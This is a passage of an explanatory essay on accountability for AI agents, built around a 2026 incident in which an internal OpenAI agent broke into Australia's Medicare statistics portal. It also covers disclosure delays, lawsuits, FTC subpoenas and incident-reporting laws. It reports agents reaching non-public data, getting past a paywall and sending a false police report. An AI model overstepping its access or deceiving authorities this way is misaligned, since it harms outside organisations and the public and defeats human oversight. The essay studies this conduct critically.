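In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The timeline below comes mainly from government emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

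| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
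| By 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

OpenAI had sent its email to an address for security tips from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted data. Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

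A person who deliberately broke into the portal could be prosecuted. But Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did, so criminal law has something like a responsibility gap here. A moral gap is much harder to find, because people at OpenAI chose to run an agent without the usual safeguards where it could reach other organisations' systems. The company also waited about four weeks after recording the breach before telling the victim, and the agent's unpredictability cannot explain that delay.

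The Australian government responded to the breach with a taskforce and a rapid review, and it now has a stronger case for an AI safety law in 2027. None of these steps makes anyone liable. In November 2026 four American advocacy groups cited the breach in a lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents also sent a false report to Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. The groups want a court order against the companies' practices, not compensation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

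### Regulators and reporting duties

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation of AI companies in summer 2026. It has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Axios also reported that the agency planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products.

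A subpoena is a request for evidence and does not mean a company broke the law. The FTC can act against deceptive practices without proving intent to deceive. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. But these powers protect consumers, so they fit a misleading safety claim better than a break-in at a foreign government's website.

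Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Their main claim is that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). This may be easier to prove than a claim that a conversation caused a death, because the states can compare OpenAI's advertising with its internal documents. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

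California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. California's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, so it would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. A report to a state agency also doesn't guarantee that the victim hears about it.

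### Liability, blame and cases nobody brings

Courts have readily held companies and professionals liable when they already had a clear duty, as Air Canada and the lawyers did. This counts against the idea that nobody can be held responsible when a machine is involved. The liability of developers is less settled. OpenAI won *Walters*, the parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle, and *Raine* has not reached a verdict.

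Liability does not always imply blame. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, partly because the company can spread the cost across its customers and can do more than they can to make the product safer. If the Raines won only on that basis, they would receive compensation without a finding that OpenAI had acted wrongly. This might satisfy Gogoshin, who thinks victims can get what they need without anyone deserving blame, but not a critic who wants a court to condemn the company. Conversely, OpenAI's delay in telling Australia may have been wrong even if no law required it to act sooner.

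A settlement establishes even less about who is to blame. A company may pay because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, and a family may accept because it can't face years of litigation. There is no verdict, and internal documents that would have come out at a trial may stay private.

Many harms never reach a court. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and access to a cheap tribunal, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover C$650. A job applicant whom a biased model marks down usually sees only a rejection, with no evidence that a model was involved. Even a government agency can miss a breach. Services Australia began investigating the Medicare breach only after OpenAI's email, nearly three months after the agent got in.
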